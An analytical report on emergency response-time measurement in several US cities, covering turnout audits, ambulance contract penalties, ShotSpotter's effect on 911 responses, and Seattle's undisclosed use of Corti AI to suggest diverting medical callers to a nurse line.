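San Diego's fire department aims for a crew to reach 90% of the most urgent medical calls within 6 minutes 30 seconds. From fiscal 2023 to 2025, crews arrived within that time on about 70% of these calls, and the department missed its goal in all nine council districts. The department starts timing when the fire crew gets its alert, so the measure excludes the time the dispatcher spends on triage after sending the ambulance.

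Until fiscal 2019, the department's published measure allowed 7 minutes 30 seconds from when fire dispatch received the 911 call. The department replaced that measure at about the time it changed the dispatch procedure. The new measure left out the delay that the procedure added, though there is no evidence that managers intended to conceal anything. Firehouse attributes the missed goals partly to the 2019 procedure, but that delay comes before the new measure starts timing, so it cannot cause a crew to miss the new goal.

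| Stage of a Level 1 call | Time taken | Department's standard | Counts towards the 6:30 goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage after sending the ambulance | 1:26 on average | None for this gap | No |
| Turnout | 2:54 on average | 1:30 by day, 2:00 at night | Yes |
| Travel | 5:51 at the 90th centile in fiscal 2025 | 5:00 | Yes |

The auditors concluded that slow turnout was the main reason for the missed goals. Crews met the department's turnout standard only 3% to 6% of the time, but its travel standard 85% of the time. They also turned out 11 seconds faster for fires than for medical calls, even though fires require more protective clothing. In its budget documents, the department had blamed a shortage of fire stations, which would lengthen travel time rather than turnout time.

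Measured turnout time depends on which of two timestamps an analyst uses. Firefighters press a button to acknowledge the alert, often before the vehicle moves, and a GPS unit records when it starts moving. Consultants who used the button time in 2017 reported a turnout of 1 minute 28 seconds and judged the 90-second goal realistic. The button time makes turnout look shorter and travel longer, which strengthens the case for building stations. The GPS time can be 10 to 20 seconds late, but even after subtracting that delay, the average crew took much longer than the standard allows. The department had not regularly compared stations, partly because firefighters disputed the accuracy of the data.

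Fire officials told Firehouse that 911 calls had risen by 20% in recent years. Cody Williams, who oversees dispatch, said that an 18% rise in response times "would have happened regardless of a process change". Rising demand can lengthen travel, but the auditors compared two procedures on the same calls, so it does not explain the 58 seconds. Fifty-eight seconds is 18% of 5:26, so Williams may have mistaken the estimated effect of the procedure for a rise over time.

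Higher demand is a better argument for keeping the new procedure, because an available fire crew matters more when calls are frequent. In the department's formal reply, Chief Robert Logan mentioned call volume only as context and accepted all three recommendations.

The city council had little information to judge any of this. The fire department publishes figures for answering calls and for arrival, but not for turnout or travel separately, and it was not required to present these figures to the council. Council members had not asked for more, partly because residents had not complained. Meanwhile, the city cut Engine 80, which ran only at busy times, to save about $615,000 in fiscal 2026. The year before, the engine had answered 8% of the most serious calls in the city's busiest district. By March 2027, the department must produce its first annual report on each stage of a response, including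 a comparison of the two dispatch procedures.

### Turnout and hospital waits in Sacramento

Sacramento's fire department had no turnout goal. The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Emergency Medical Services* (2026) measured its crews against a national standard of 60 seconds for 90% of medical calls. In 2024, crews left within 60 seconds 60% of the time. San Diego's crews did so only 1% to 2% of the time, but the two cities may record departure differently.

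The share fell to about 20% in the early morning and rose above 70% around midday. Most crews work 24-hour shifts and have to sleep, so San Diego gives them a longer limit at night. The auditors recommended adopting the 60-second standard for all hours. They also suggested comparing these crews with new ambulance staff who work 12-hour shifts, which would help show whether tiredness or poor preparation is responsible.

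Sacramento's ambulances also spent more than 7,000 hours in fiscal 2024 waiting at hospitals beyond the first 30 minutes to hand over patients, equivalent to losing about four-fifths of one ambulance running day and night. Low-urgency medical calls took about 13,700 ambulance-hours, or roughly one and a half such ambulances. Recovering this time would help, but the department has more than 20 ambulances, so neither problem alone accounts for most of its workload.

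The county raised the handover limit from 20 minutes to 30 in January 2025 and plans to return to 20 by January 2027. Until then, a hospital that takes 29 minutes meets the standard, although it would miss the permanent one by nine minutes. Average handover time did fall, from 73 minutes in December 2023 to 33 in April 2025.

### DeKalb County's penalties

The DeKalb County Office of Independent Internal Audit's *Audit of E911 Call Response Times* (2026) found that the county's recorded call times were unreliable. When auditors traced call records through three systems, the creation times disagreed in three of nine cases. Managers explained that the recorded start depends on when each call taker opens the entry screen. Five of 20 dispatch records also contained default dates from 1900.

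The auditors chose these small samples by judgement, so the samples do not show how common the errors are. The auditors considered the data good enough to reveal large problems but not to measure them precisely. They found that call takers had answered only 65% of emergency calls within 15 seconds, against a standard of 90%. A few wrong timestamps would not close that gap, but they could easily make a service at 89% appear to pass. For some ambulances, Seattle did not track waits at all.

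The county pays a private company, American Medical Response, to run its ambulances. The company must meet time limits on 90% of calls and pays penalties when it falls short, so the contract helps set the company's objective. From September to December 2024, it met a 12-minute limit on 59% of calls in the three most urgent categories. From January to May 2025, under new terms, it met a limit of 10:59 on 83% of Priority 1 calls and 14:59 on 81% of Priority 2 and 3 calls. The improvement for Priority 1 is encouraging, although the earlier figure combined all three categories. Part of the apparent gain for Priority 2 and 3 may come from the extra three minutes.

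The new terms charged the company $150 for each hour it failed to staff a required ambulance. The auditors warned that paying the charge could be cheaper than running the ambulance. According to the Sacramento Office of the City Auditor, labour, fuel and maintenance for an ambulance there come to about $150 an hour, before administrative costs. If DeKalb's costs are similar, staffing the ambulance would cost the company about as much as the charge, or more, though it could also earn fees by carrying patients.

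The penalty for slow responses was even weaker, at $1,000 for each percentage point by which the company missed a quarterly target. Falling seven points short would cost it $7,000, while running one more ambulance day and night for a quarter would take about $330,000 at Sacramento's hourly cost. A further charge of $250 for each response of 30 minutes or more gave the company some reason to avoid the longest delays.

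Measuring by the quarter can also hide bad weeks. Suppose a company meets its limit on 92% of calls for eleven weeks and on 79% for two, with the same number of calls each week. Its quarterly result is exactly 90%, so it meets the target and pays no penalty.

The auditors did not establish that the company had left ambulances unstaffed to save money, and they postponed testing the new penalties to a later audit. The county agreed with the finding. It raised the hourly penalty to $200 in a contract due to start in July 2026 but kept the quarterly process for the existing contract. The higher penalty probably removes the incentive to leave ambulances unstaffed if the company's costs are near Sacramento's, but not if overheads raise those costs well above $200.

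### Programs the auditors took as given

DeKalb's auditors came closest to examining an objective, but it was a contractor's objective, not a program's. In its reply, the county mentions that the company has reworked the software behind its plan for where ambulances wait between calls. Coverage models were built for that decision, but the auditors did not examine what the software maximises.

San Diego's dispatch system automatically identifies the nearest available vehicle. Another program, RoboCAD, automated the dispatch of fire crews to medical calls and cut processing time by 42 seconds. The auditors credited this technology with speeding up dispatch but did not ask whether sending the nearest crew leaves a busy district without cover. Oakland's auditors recommended a nearest-officer rule for urgent calls without testing alternatives.

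Auditors could test these programs without reading their code. San Diego's auditors estimated how past calls would have gone if fire crews had received their alerts earlier. The same method could compare sending the nearest vehicle with a rule that preserves coverage for later calls, provided the simulation tracks which vehicles each decision leaves free. Auditors would need to report the slowest responses in each area as well as the average.

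### What unequal response times can prove

The San Diego Office of the City Auditor reviewed medical research that has linked lower socioeconomic status with slower emergency responses and worse health outcomes. Its review also describes a New York study that groups influences on response time into the built environment, such as traffic; operations, such as dispatch policy; and residents' characteristics, such as language. A gap in response times between rich and poor areas could come from any of these.

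San Diego was an exception to the usual pattern. In District 9, which the auditors class as historically underserved, nine in ten of the most urgent calls got a fire crew within 7 minutes 37 seconds of the crew being alerted. In District 4, also underserved, the time was 8 minutes 14 seconds. District 1 was the slowest, at 9 minutes 24 seconds. Slower districts tended to be larger and to have fewer calls. These figures are good evidence against a simple link between disadvantage and slow fire crews in San Diego, but they do not cover ambulances, the wait before the alert, or differences within a district.

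Another problem with national comparisons is that they combine services that work at different speeds. Suppose one city responds to everyone in an average of 6 minutes and another in 10. Each has 100 calls, but poor patients make 20 of them in the faster city and 80 in the slower one. Across both cities, poor patients wait an average of 9.2 minutes and the rest wait 6.8, although neither city responds more slowly to its own poor patients.

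That gap would still disadvantage poor patients, and governments might reduce it by funding more ambulances in the slower city. But the gap would not be evidence of an unfair dispatch rule in either city. Comparing neighbourhoods within each city would remove this distortion, though differences in roads, stations and demand would remain.

Breaking the response into stages narrows the possible causes. In Oakland, almost all of the two-hour gap for Priority 2 calls arose before a dispatcher assigned an officer, so longer drives cannot explain it. The remaining possible causes are too few officers in the east, more time-consuming incidents and the rule against sending officers across area boundaries. To measure the rule's effect, an analyst would have to simulate the same calls and officers with and without it.

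### Gunshot sensors and 911 callers in Chicago

A police department can also slow its response to callers by giving officers more urgent work. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. Police managers in Chicago chose to prioritise these alerts and send officers to the scene of each one, which took officers away from other calls. An investigation lasted about 20 minutes and from 2019 to 2023 involved an average of 3.35 officers, so a typical alert used more than an hour of officer time.

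Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how this affected people who called 911. Chicago introduced the sensors in different police districts at different times between 2016 and 2022, so the researchers could compare changes in response times in districts that had just received sensors with changes in districts that had not. For Priority 1 calls, the most urgent, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers after the sensors arrived, and the total time from call to arrival rose 13%. The probability of an arrest also fell.

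Vogel (2024), in *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?*, reports that an earlier draft of the study put the delays at one minute for dispatch and nearly two for arrival. Vogel describes the result as a comparison between responses to sensor alerts and other responses, but the study compares responses to 911 calls with and without the sensors in operation. It can therefore detect delays for people who had nothing to do with a shooting.

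As in the English dispatch pilots, the comparison group helps rule out wider causes, such as a citywide staff shortage. The result could still be wrong if the city installed sensors first in districts where response times would have worsened anyway. Topper and Ferrazares published the study in the *Journal of Human Resources* in July 2026.

The sensors seem to help police reach gunfire sooner. Research in Chicago and Kansas City, summarised by the National Institute of Justice, found faster responses to shootings. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. The research also found improvements in locating victims and recovering evidence, but no increase in arrests or convictions for gun crimes and no reduction in those crimes, according to the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024).

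These findings are compatible with slower responses to 911 calls. If a department measures only how fast it reaches gunfire, the sensors look like a clear success, because that measure leaves out callers who wait while officers investigate an alert. A fair evaluation would weigh lives saved among shooting victims against harm to other callers, and neither response-time figure measures those outcomes.

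Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that average Priority 1 response times then fell by 4.2 minutes in the beats that had them. That is more than twice the delay that the early draft by Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the sensors, so something besides switching them off probably contributed to the drop.

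The result became part of a political dispute in June 2026. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes how Brian Hopkins, chair of the city council's public safety committee, planned to challenge the method at a hearing, while Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the programme, supported the report. The committee lost its quorum before it could hold the discussion.

SoundThinking calls the comparison "not a rigorous causal evaluation" in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. It also objects that the comparison ignores the system's main purpose, getting help to shootings that nobody reports. That objection is a reason to measure the benefit as well, but it does not rebut the evidence from the staggered rollout that other callers waited longer.

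## Software that sorts emergency callers, 2019–2026

Most dispatch programs choose a vehicle after a person has judged how urgent the call is. Newer software analyses the call and influences that judgement. Some of it alerts dispatchers to a possible cardiac arrest, and a false alarm sends a crew hurrying to someone less ill than the alert suggested. Other software suggests which callers can do without an immediate ambulance, and a mistake can leave a seriously ill person waiting.

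The Danish company Corti has supplied software that detects possible cardiac arrests and software that suggests when to hold back ambulances. Copenhagen's emergency service tested the cardiac arrest alerts in a randomised trial. Seattle's fire department used the ambulance suggestions for more than two years without telling callers.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Dispatchers miss some cardiac arrests, partly because a dying patient may still gasp and the caller mistakes this for breathing. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help. From September 2018 to December 2019, the program analysed 169,049 emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. It showed the dispatcher an alert for a random half of the flagged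 calls.

| Flagged calls | Alert shown | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

Chance could easily produce a difference of 2.6 percentage points with these numbers. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The alerts may have helped a little, but the trial did not establish that they did.

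The result was disappointing because the program, on its own, flagged 85% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5%. But even without an alert, dispatchers recognised nine in ten of the arrests it flagged. They also had reason to doubt the alerts, since only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest. A program can therefore outperform dispatchers without improving their decisions, and only a test of the two together can show whether it improves them.

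### Seattle's agreement with Corti and an early warning

Seattle's fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The agreement described a program that would learn from recordings of 911 calls and could "analyze voices, listen for intonation, filter background noises". The department also rebuilt its call-taking process around custom Corti software.

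At first the department used the AI only to check finished calls. Corti says staff had been copying timestamps into spreadsheets by hand, and that reviewing one call could take 30 to 40 minutes. The AI could check far more calls to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Mistakes in these reviews would not delay an ambulance, though they might be unfair to a dispatcher.

Also in 2019, a city technology officer warned the fire department in a memo that using AI on medical calls could lead to unfair treatment of some groups of callers. The memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) says these recommendations "apparently went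 almost nowhere".

The warning was well founded. Researchers ran nearly 20 hours of speech from five American cities through five speech-recognition systems, which got an average of 35 words in 100 wrong for black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The results show that a system's average accuracy can hide much worse results for one group, though they do not show how well Corti's program works, and speech recognition has improved since then. Seattle could check for this by comparing the program's error rates for different groups of callers, but in May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes.

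### A nurse line without time limits

In February 2022 Seattle's dispatchers began transferring some callers with minor problems to nurses at a call centre in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. AMR takes most of Seattle's less serious patients to hospital.

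The fire department changed AMR's contract that year. Until then, the city had generally required the company's ambulances to arrive within time limits, with penalties for lateness. The change exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from both the limits and the tracking of waits, as Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the city council's public safety committee at the time, later said she had not known about the exemption. Tim Burgess, a deputy mayor from 2022 to 2025, said the same, according to Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*.

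The exemption can improve the contractor's reported performance even if no ambulance arrives sooner. Suppose 1,000 people need an ambulance in a month, and 120 of them would wait longer than the limit. Dispatchers transfer 100 callers to the nurse line, including 40 of those 120.

| | Everyone counted | 100 callers transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Callers in the official figures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Late responses in the official figures | 120 | 80 |
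| Reported share on time | 88% | 91% |
| Share of all 1,000 on time, if everyone transferred waits too long | 88% | 82% |

With a target of 90%, the contractor would go from failing to passing while the service got worse. But if most of the transferred callers needed only advice, the change would free ambulances and help everyone else. The official figure would rise in both cases because it doesn't measure how the transferred callers fared. English services also had a hidden wait when a car arrived before the ambulance and stopped the clock, but they at least measured how long the car took.

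Seattle dispatchers transferred about 7,400 calls in 2024, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026). The City of Seattle's *2025 Public Safety Forum* (2025) lists about 81,500 medical responses that year. The transfers made up 8% or 9% of medical calls, depending on whether the city's count includes them.

About 14% of the transferred calls, or just over 1,000, ended in a ride-share trip to an emergency room. AMR says nurses order these rides only for patients who agree, such as someone with a broken finger. One patient, Gena Shapiro, had once waited four hours for an ambulance. When she called again with severe knee pain, she accepted an Uber. She uses a walker, but the nurse told her to be outside within five minutes, and the driver left her at the wrong hospital entrance.

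Most callers sent to the nurse line still go to hospital by ambulance. If that was true in 2024, more than 3,700 people travelled in ambulances whose arrival times the city did not track. The number of transfers is therefore much higher than the number of ambulance journeys avoided, although the nurse line lets AMR postpone some journeys until it is less busy.

The contract also gives AMR a reason to serve patients sent directly by a 911 dispatcher before those sent by the nurse line. Suppose AMR has one free ambulance and two patients waiting. One came directly from a 911 dispatcher, and AMR must reach them within a time limit. The other came through the nurse line and has already waited three hours. Serving the first patient avoids a possible penalty, and AMR faces no penalty for leaving the second to wait. That may be the right medical choice each time, but if new 911 patients keep arriving,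 the nurse-line patient can wait indefinitely.

Some other cities limit this risk by keeping time standards for ambulances that nurses order, or by automatically raising a patient's priority after a delay. Seattle could add a similar constraint with a generous limit, such as two hours, which would still let urgent patients go first. Just recording the waits would not slow any ambulance.

### Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

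In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling 911 several more times, and later died in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she never received care.

The city and AMR denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she died and whether the wait killed her. AMR settled the case in the summer of 2026. The contract permitted such a wait, and the city cannot tell how unusual it was because it has no record of how long other nurse-line patients waited.

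Corti's program played no part in Hogan's transfer because it did not begin suggesting transfers until December 2023. Her case is evidence about the nurse line and its contract, which were both still in place when the department added AI.

### Suggestions during live calls

Since December 2023 the program has analysed every 911 medical call in progress. When it classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, it displays a message on the dispatcher's screen suggesting a transfer. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said that the message depends on "the words that the caller is using, the pace, the tone". If so, accents are only one possible source of error, because a disability can slow a person's speech and some people sound calm when they are in great danger.

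The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller and faces no penalty for ignoring the message. The department stresses this important safeguard. How well it works depends on how often dispatchers reject bad suggestions.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 medical callers are suitable for the nurse line. The program flags 80 of them, along with 5% of the other 900, or 45 people, so more than a third of its 125 suggestions are wrong. If dispatchers reject two-thirds of the wrong suggestions, they transfer 15 people who needed a faster response, but if they grow used to accepting suggestions and reject only a third, they transfer 30. These figures are invented, but the department could calculate the real ones from its records of suggestions and transfers and from each patient's outcome.

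Officials have described messages that suggest a transfer but none that warn against one. These messages can prevent a dispatcher from sending an unnecessary ambulance, but not from transferring a seriously ill patient. The program is therefore likely to increase the number of transfers, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

### The reported rise in transfers

Transfers to the nurse line rose. In a 2024 Corti news release, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase. A department spokesperson told Beekman in 2026 that the true increase was 32%. Neither figure came with comparison dates, and neither comparison had a control group. Some of the increase could be due to heavier demand or dispatchers becoming familiar with a fairly new service.

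If the 7,400 transfers in 2024 were 32% more than in the year before, about 1,800 additional callers went to the nurse line. If they were 50% more, nearly 2,500 did. Neither figure shows whether those callers were the right ones to transfer. Corti says the transfers followed the department's protocols, but this does not show what happened to the patients.

Sayre had hoped the messages would also make dispatchers more consistent, but he said at a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. Consistency matters for equity because a caller's chance of getting an ambulance should not depend on who answers the phone. Suppose one dispatcher transfers 5% of callers and another transfers 15% of similar ones. If the program raises these rates to 7% and 19%, transfers go up by 30%, but the gap between the dispatchers widens.

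Even so, Sayre told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The published evidence does not support that step. The number of transfers is at best a proxy for relieving ambulances without harming patients. It would rise just as much if the program led dispatchers to transfer seriously ill people.

### The case for the program and calls to suspend it

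The department argues mainly that it has too few vehicles for a rapidly growing number of calls. A nurse may also help someone with a minor problem more quickly than an ambulance crew. A program that finds suitable callers more reliably could therefore help people on both lines. Corti says that its software supports dispatchers without replacing their judgement, and that the contract bars it from using Seattle's data to train models for other customers. The department pays about $260,000 a year for Corti's services but could not give Beekman a detailed breakdown.

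Officials did not tell callers about the program, which ran for more than two years without public review. The Urbanist reported that the city's completed AI pilots included a test of Corti on non-emergency calls, although by then the program was analysing medical calls to 911. The department first confirmed the full arrangement in May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking about it.

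At a council committee hearing that September, Scoggins said patients transferred to the nurse line were "now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the department was not tracking those calls. Bob Kettle, the committee's chair, wants the city to record how long patients wait for ambulances that nurses order, and to consider time limits. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

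Officials also told the hearing that the University of Washington was evaluating how well the program worked, but did not immediately give details. The city may have much of the data such a study needs. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) describes a system, built with the university's medical school, that links 911 dispatch records to patients' medical outcomes. To judge the program fairly, researchers would need those links for callers who went to the nurse line as well as those who got an ambulance immediately.

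The Copenhagen trial is a good model. The program could analyse every call as it does now but show its suggestion for only a random half of the calls it flags. Deaths would probably be too rare to compare, but researchers could compare repeat 911 calls, hospital admissions and the time until each patient reached care. They could also check whether wrong suggestions were more common for people with particular accents or disabilities. Comparing transferred callers with everyone else would be much less useful, because dispatchers transfer the callers who seem less ill.

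In November 2026, after the 2019 memo became public, experts called on the department to suspend the program until a public evaluation was complete. During a suspension, dispatchers could still transfer callers to the nurse line on their own judgement, as they did before December 2023. But if the program's suggestions are mostly right, suspending it would send more ambulances to minor problems and could delay help for sicker people. Nobody has published evidence on how often the suggestions are right, so a randomised trial would be better than leaving the program on for everyone or switching it off.

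The argument for tracking waits is simpler because it holds whether the suggestions are good or bad. Even if the program were suspended, ambulances ordered by nurses would still have no time limit, and a patient could again wait ten hours without the city finding out.

The department has been more open about a newer Corti product that takes notes for ambulance crews. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) says that crews tell patients about the software before using it and leave it off if a patient objects. Crews must also check the transcript and summary before copying anything into the medical record. People who call 911 get no such notice or choice, although the dispatch program may affect whether an ambulance comes.

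### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans, and wider adoption

New Orleans's 911 agency uses AI to deal with duplicate calls about road crashes. It says the tool covers "a very narrow category" of calls, according to ComplianceHub (2026). The agency's statements about the tool date from 2023, but some coverage in August 2026 described it as new. ComplianceHub criticises the agency for using it for three years without public notice.

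Filtering out duplicate calls could shorten the wait for other callers without lowering any patient's priority. Suppose a motorway crash brings 40 calls in ten minutes, all about the same two cars. If each takes a minute to answer, the 39 duplicates take up 39 minutes of call takers' time, and someone with chest pain may have to wait for an answer.

One of the 39 calls may not be a duplicate. The caller may have seen a second crash nearby or know that one of the cars has caught fire. A filter therefore needs a quick way for callers to reach a person, and the agency should include every caller who reaches the filter in its answering times. If it left them out, the published average would improve as soon as the tool took over some of the calls, much as AMR's figures can when callers move to the nurse line.

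Other agencies use AI for different parts of the job. Boston's ambulance service has used Corti to review the quality of its 911 medical calls. In Washington State, the agencies for Snohomish and Kitsap counties recently began using AI agents to answer non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also has an AI assistant for emergency calls.

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure, published on 4 December, comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. It combines centres that use the technology with those that are only considering it, so it is not an estimate of how many rely on AI during live calls. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Seattle's program goes further, since it influences who gets an ambulance.

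### Legal duties

A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city has not reviewed the fire department's use of Corti under this ordinance. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not see how the department could avoid a review. The mayor's office says it is developing rules for AI that will also cover uses the city has already approved.

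The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems as *high-risk* if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities between calls, dispatch police, fire or medical services, or triage emergency patients. These systems are allowed, but the Act imposes duties on the companies that supply them and the services that use them.

Suppliers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Services must assign competent staff to that oversight, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

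The EU AI Act does not govern Seattle's use of the software, even though its maker, Corti, is Danish. If a European service used the same program to suggest which callers could wait, the Act would almost certainly classify it as high-risk. Keeping a dispatcher in charge would not change that, because the Act also covers systems that assist human decisions.

A filter for duplicate crash calls is a harder case. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications. A supplier could argue that detecting duplicate calls is similar. A regulator could reply that deciding whether an emergency call is a duplicate means classifying it, and that a mistake could leave someone without help.

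Older dispatch software may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A program that always sends the nearest vehicle could be exempt from these duties, even though its rule also determines who waits. The Act also does not set response-time limits for ambulances. A European city could tell callers about its software, test it for bias and train its dispatchers, and still sign a contract under which some patients' waits are not recorded.
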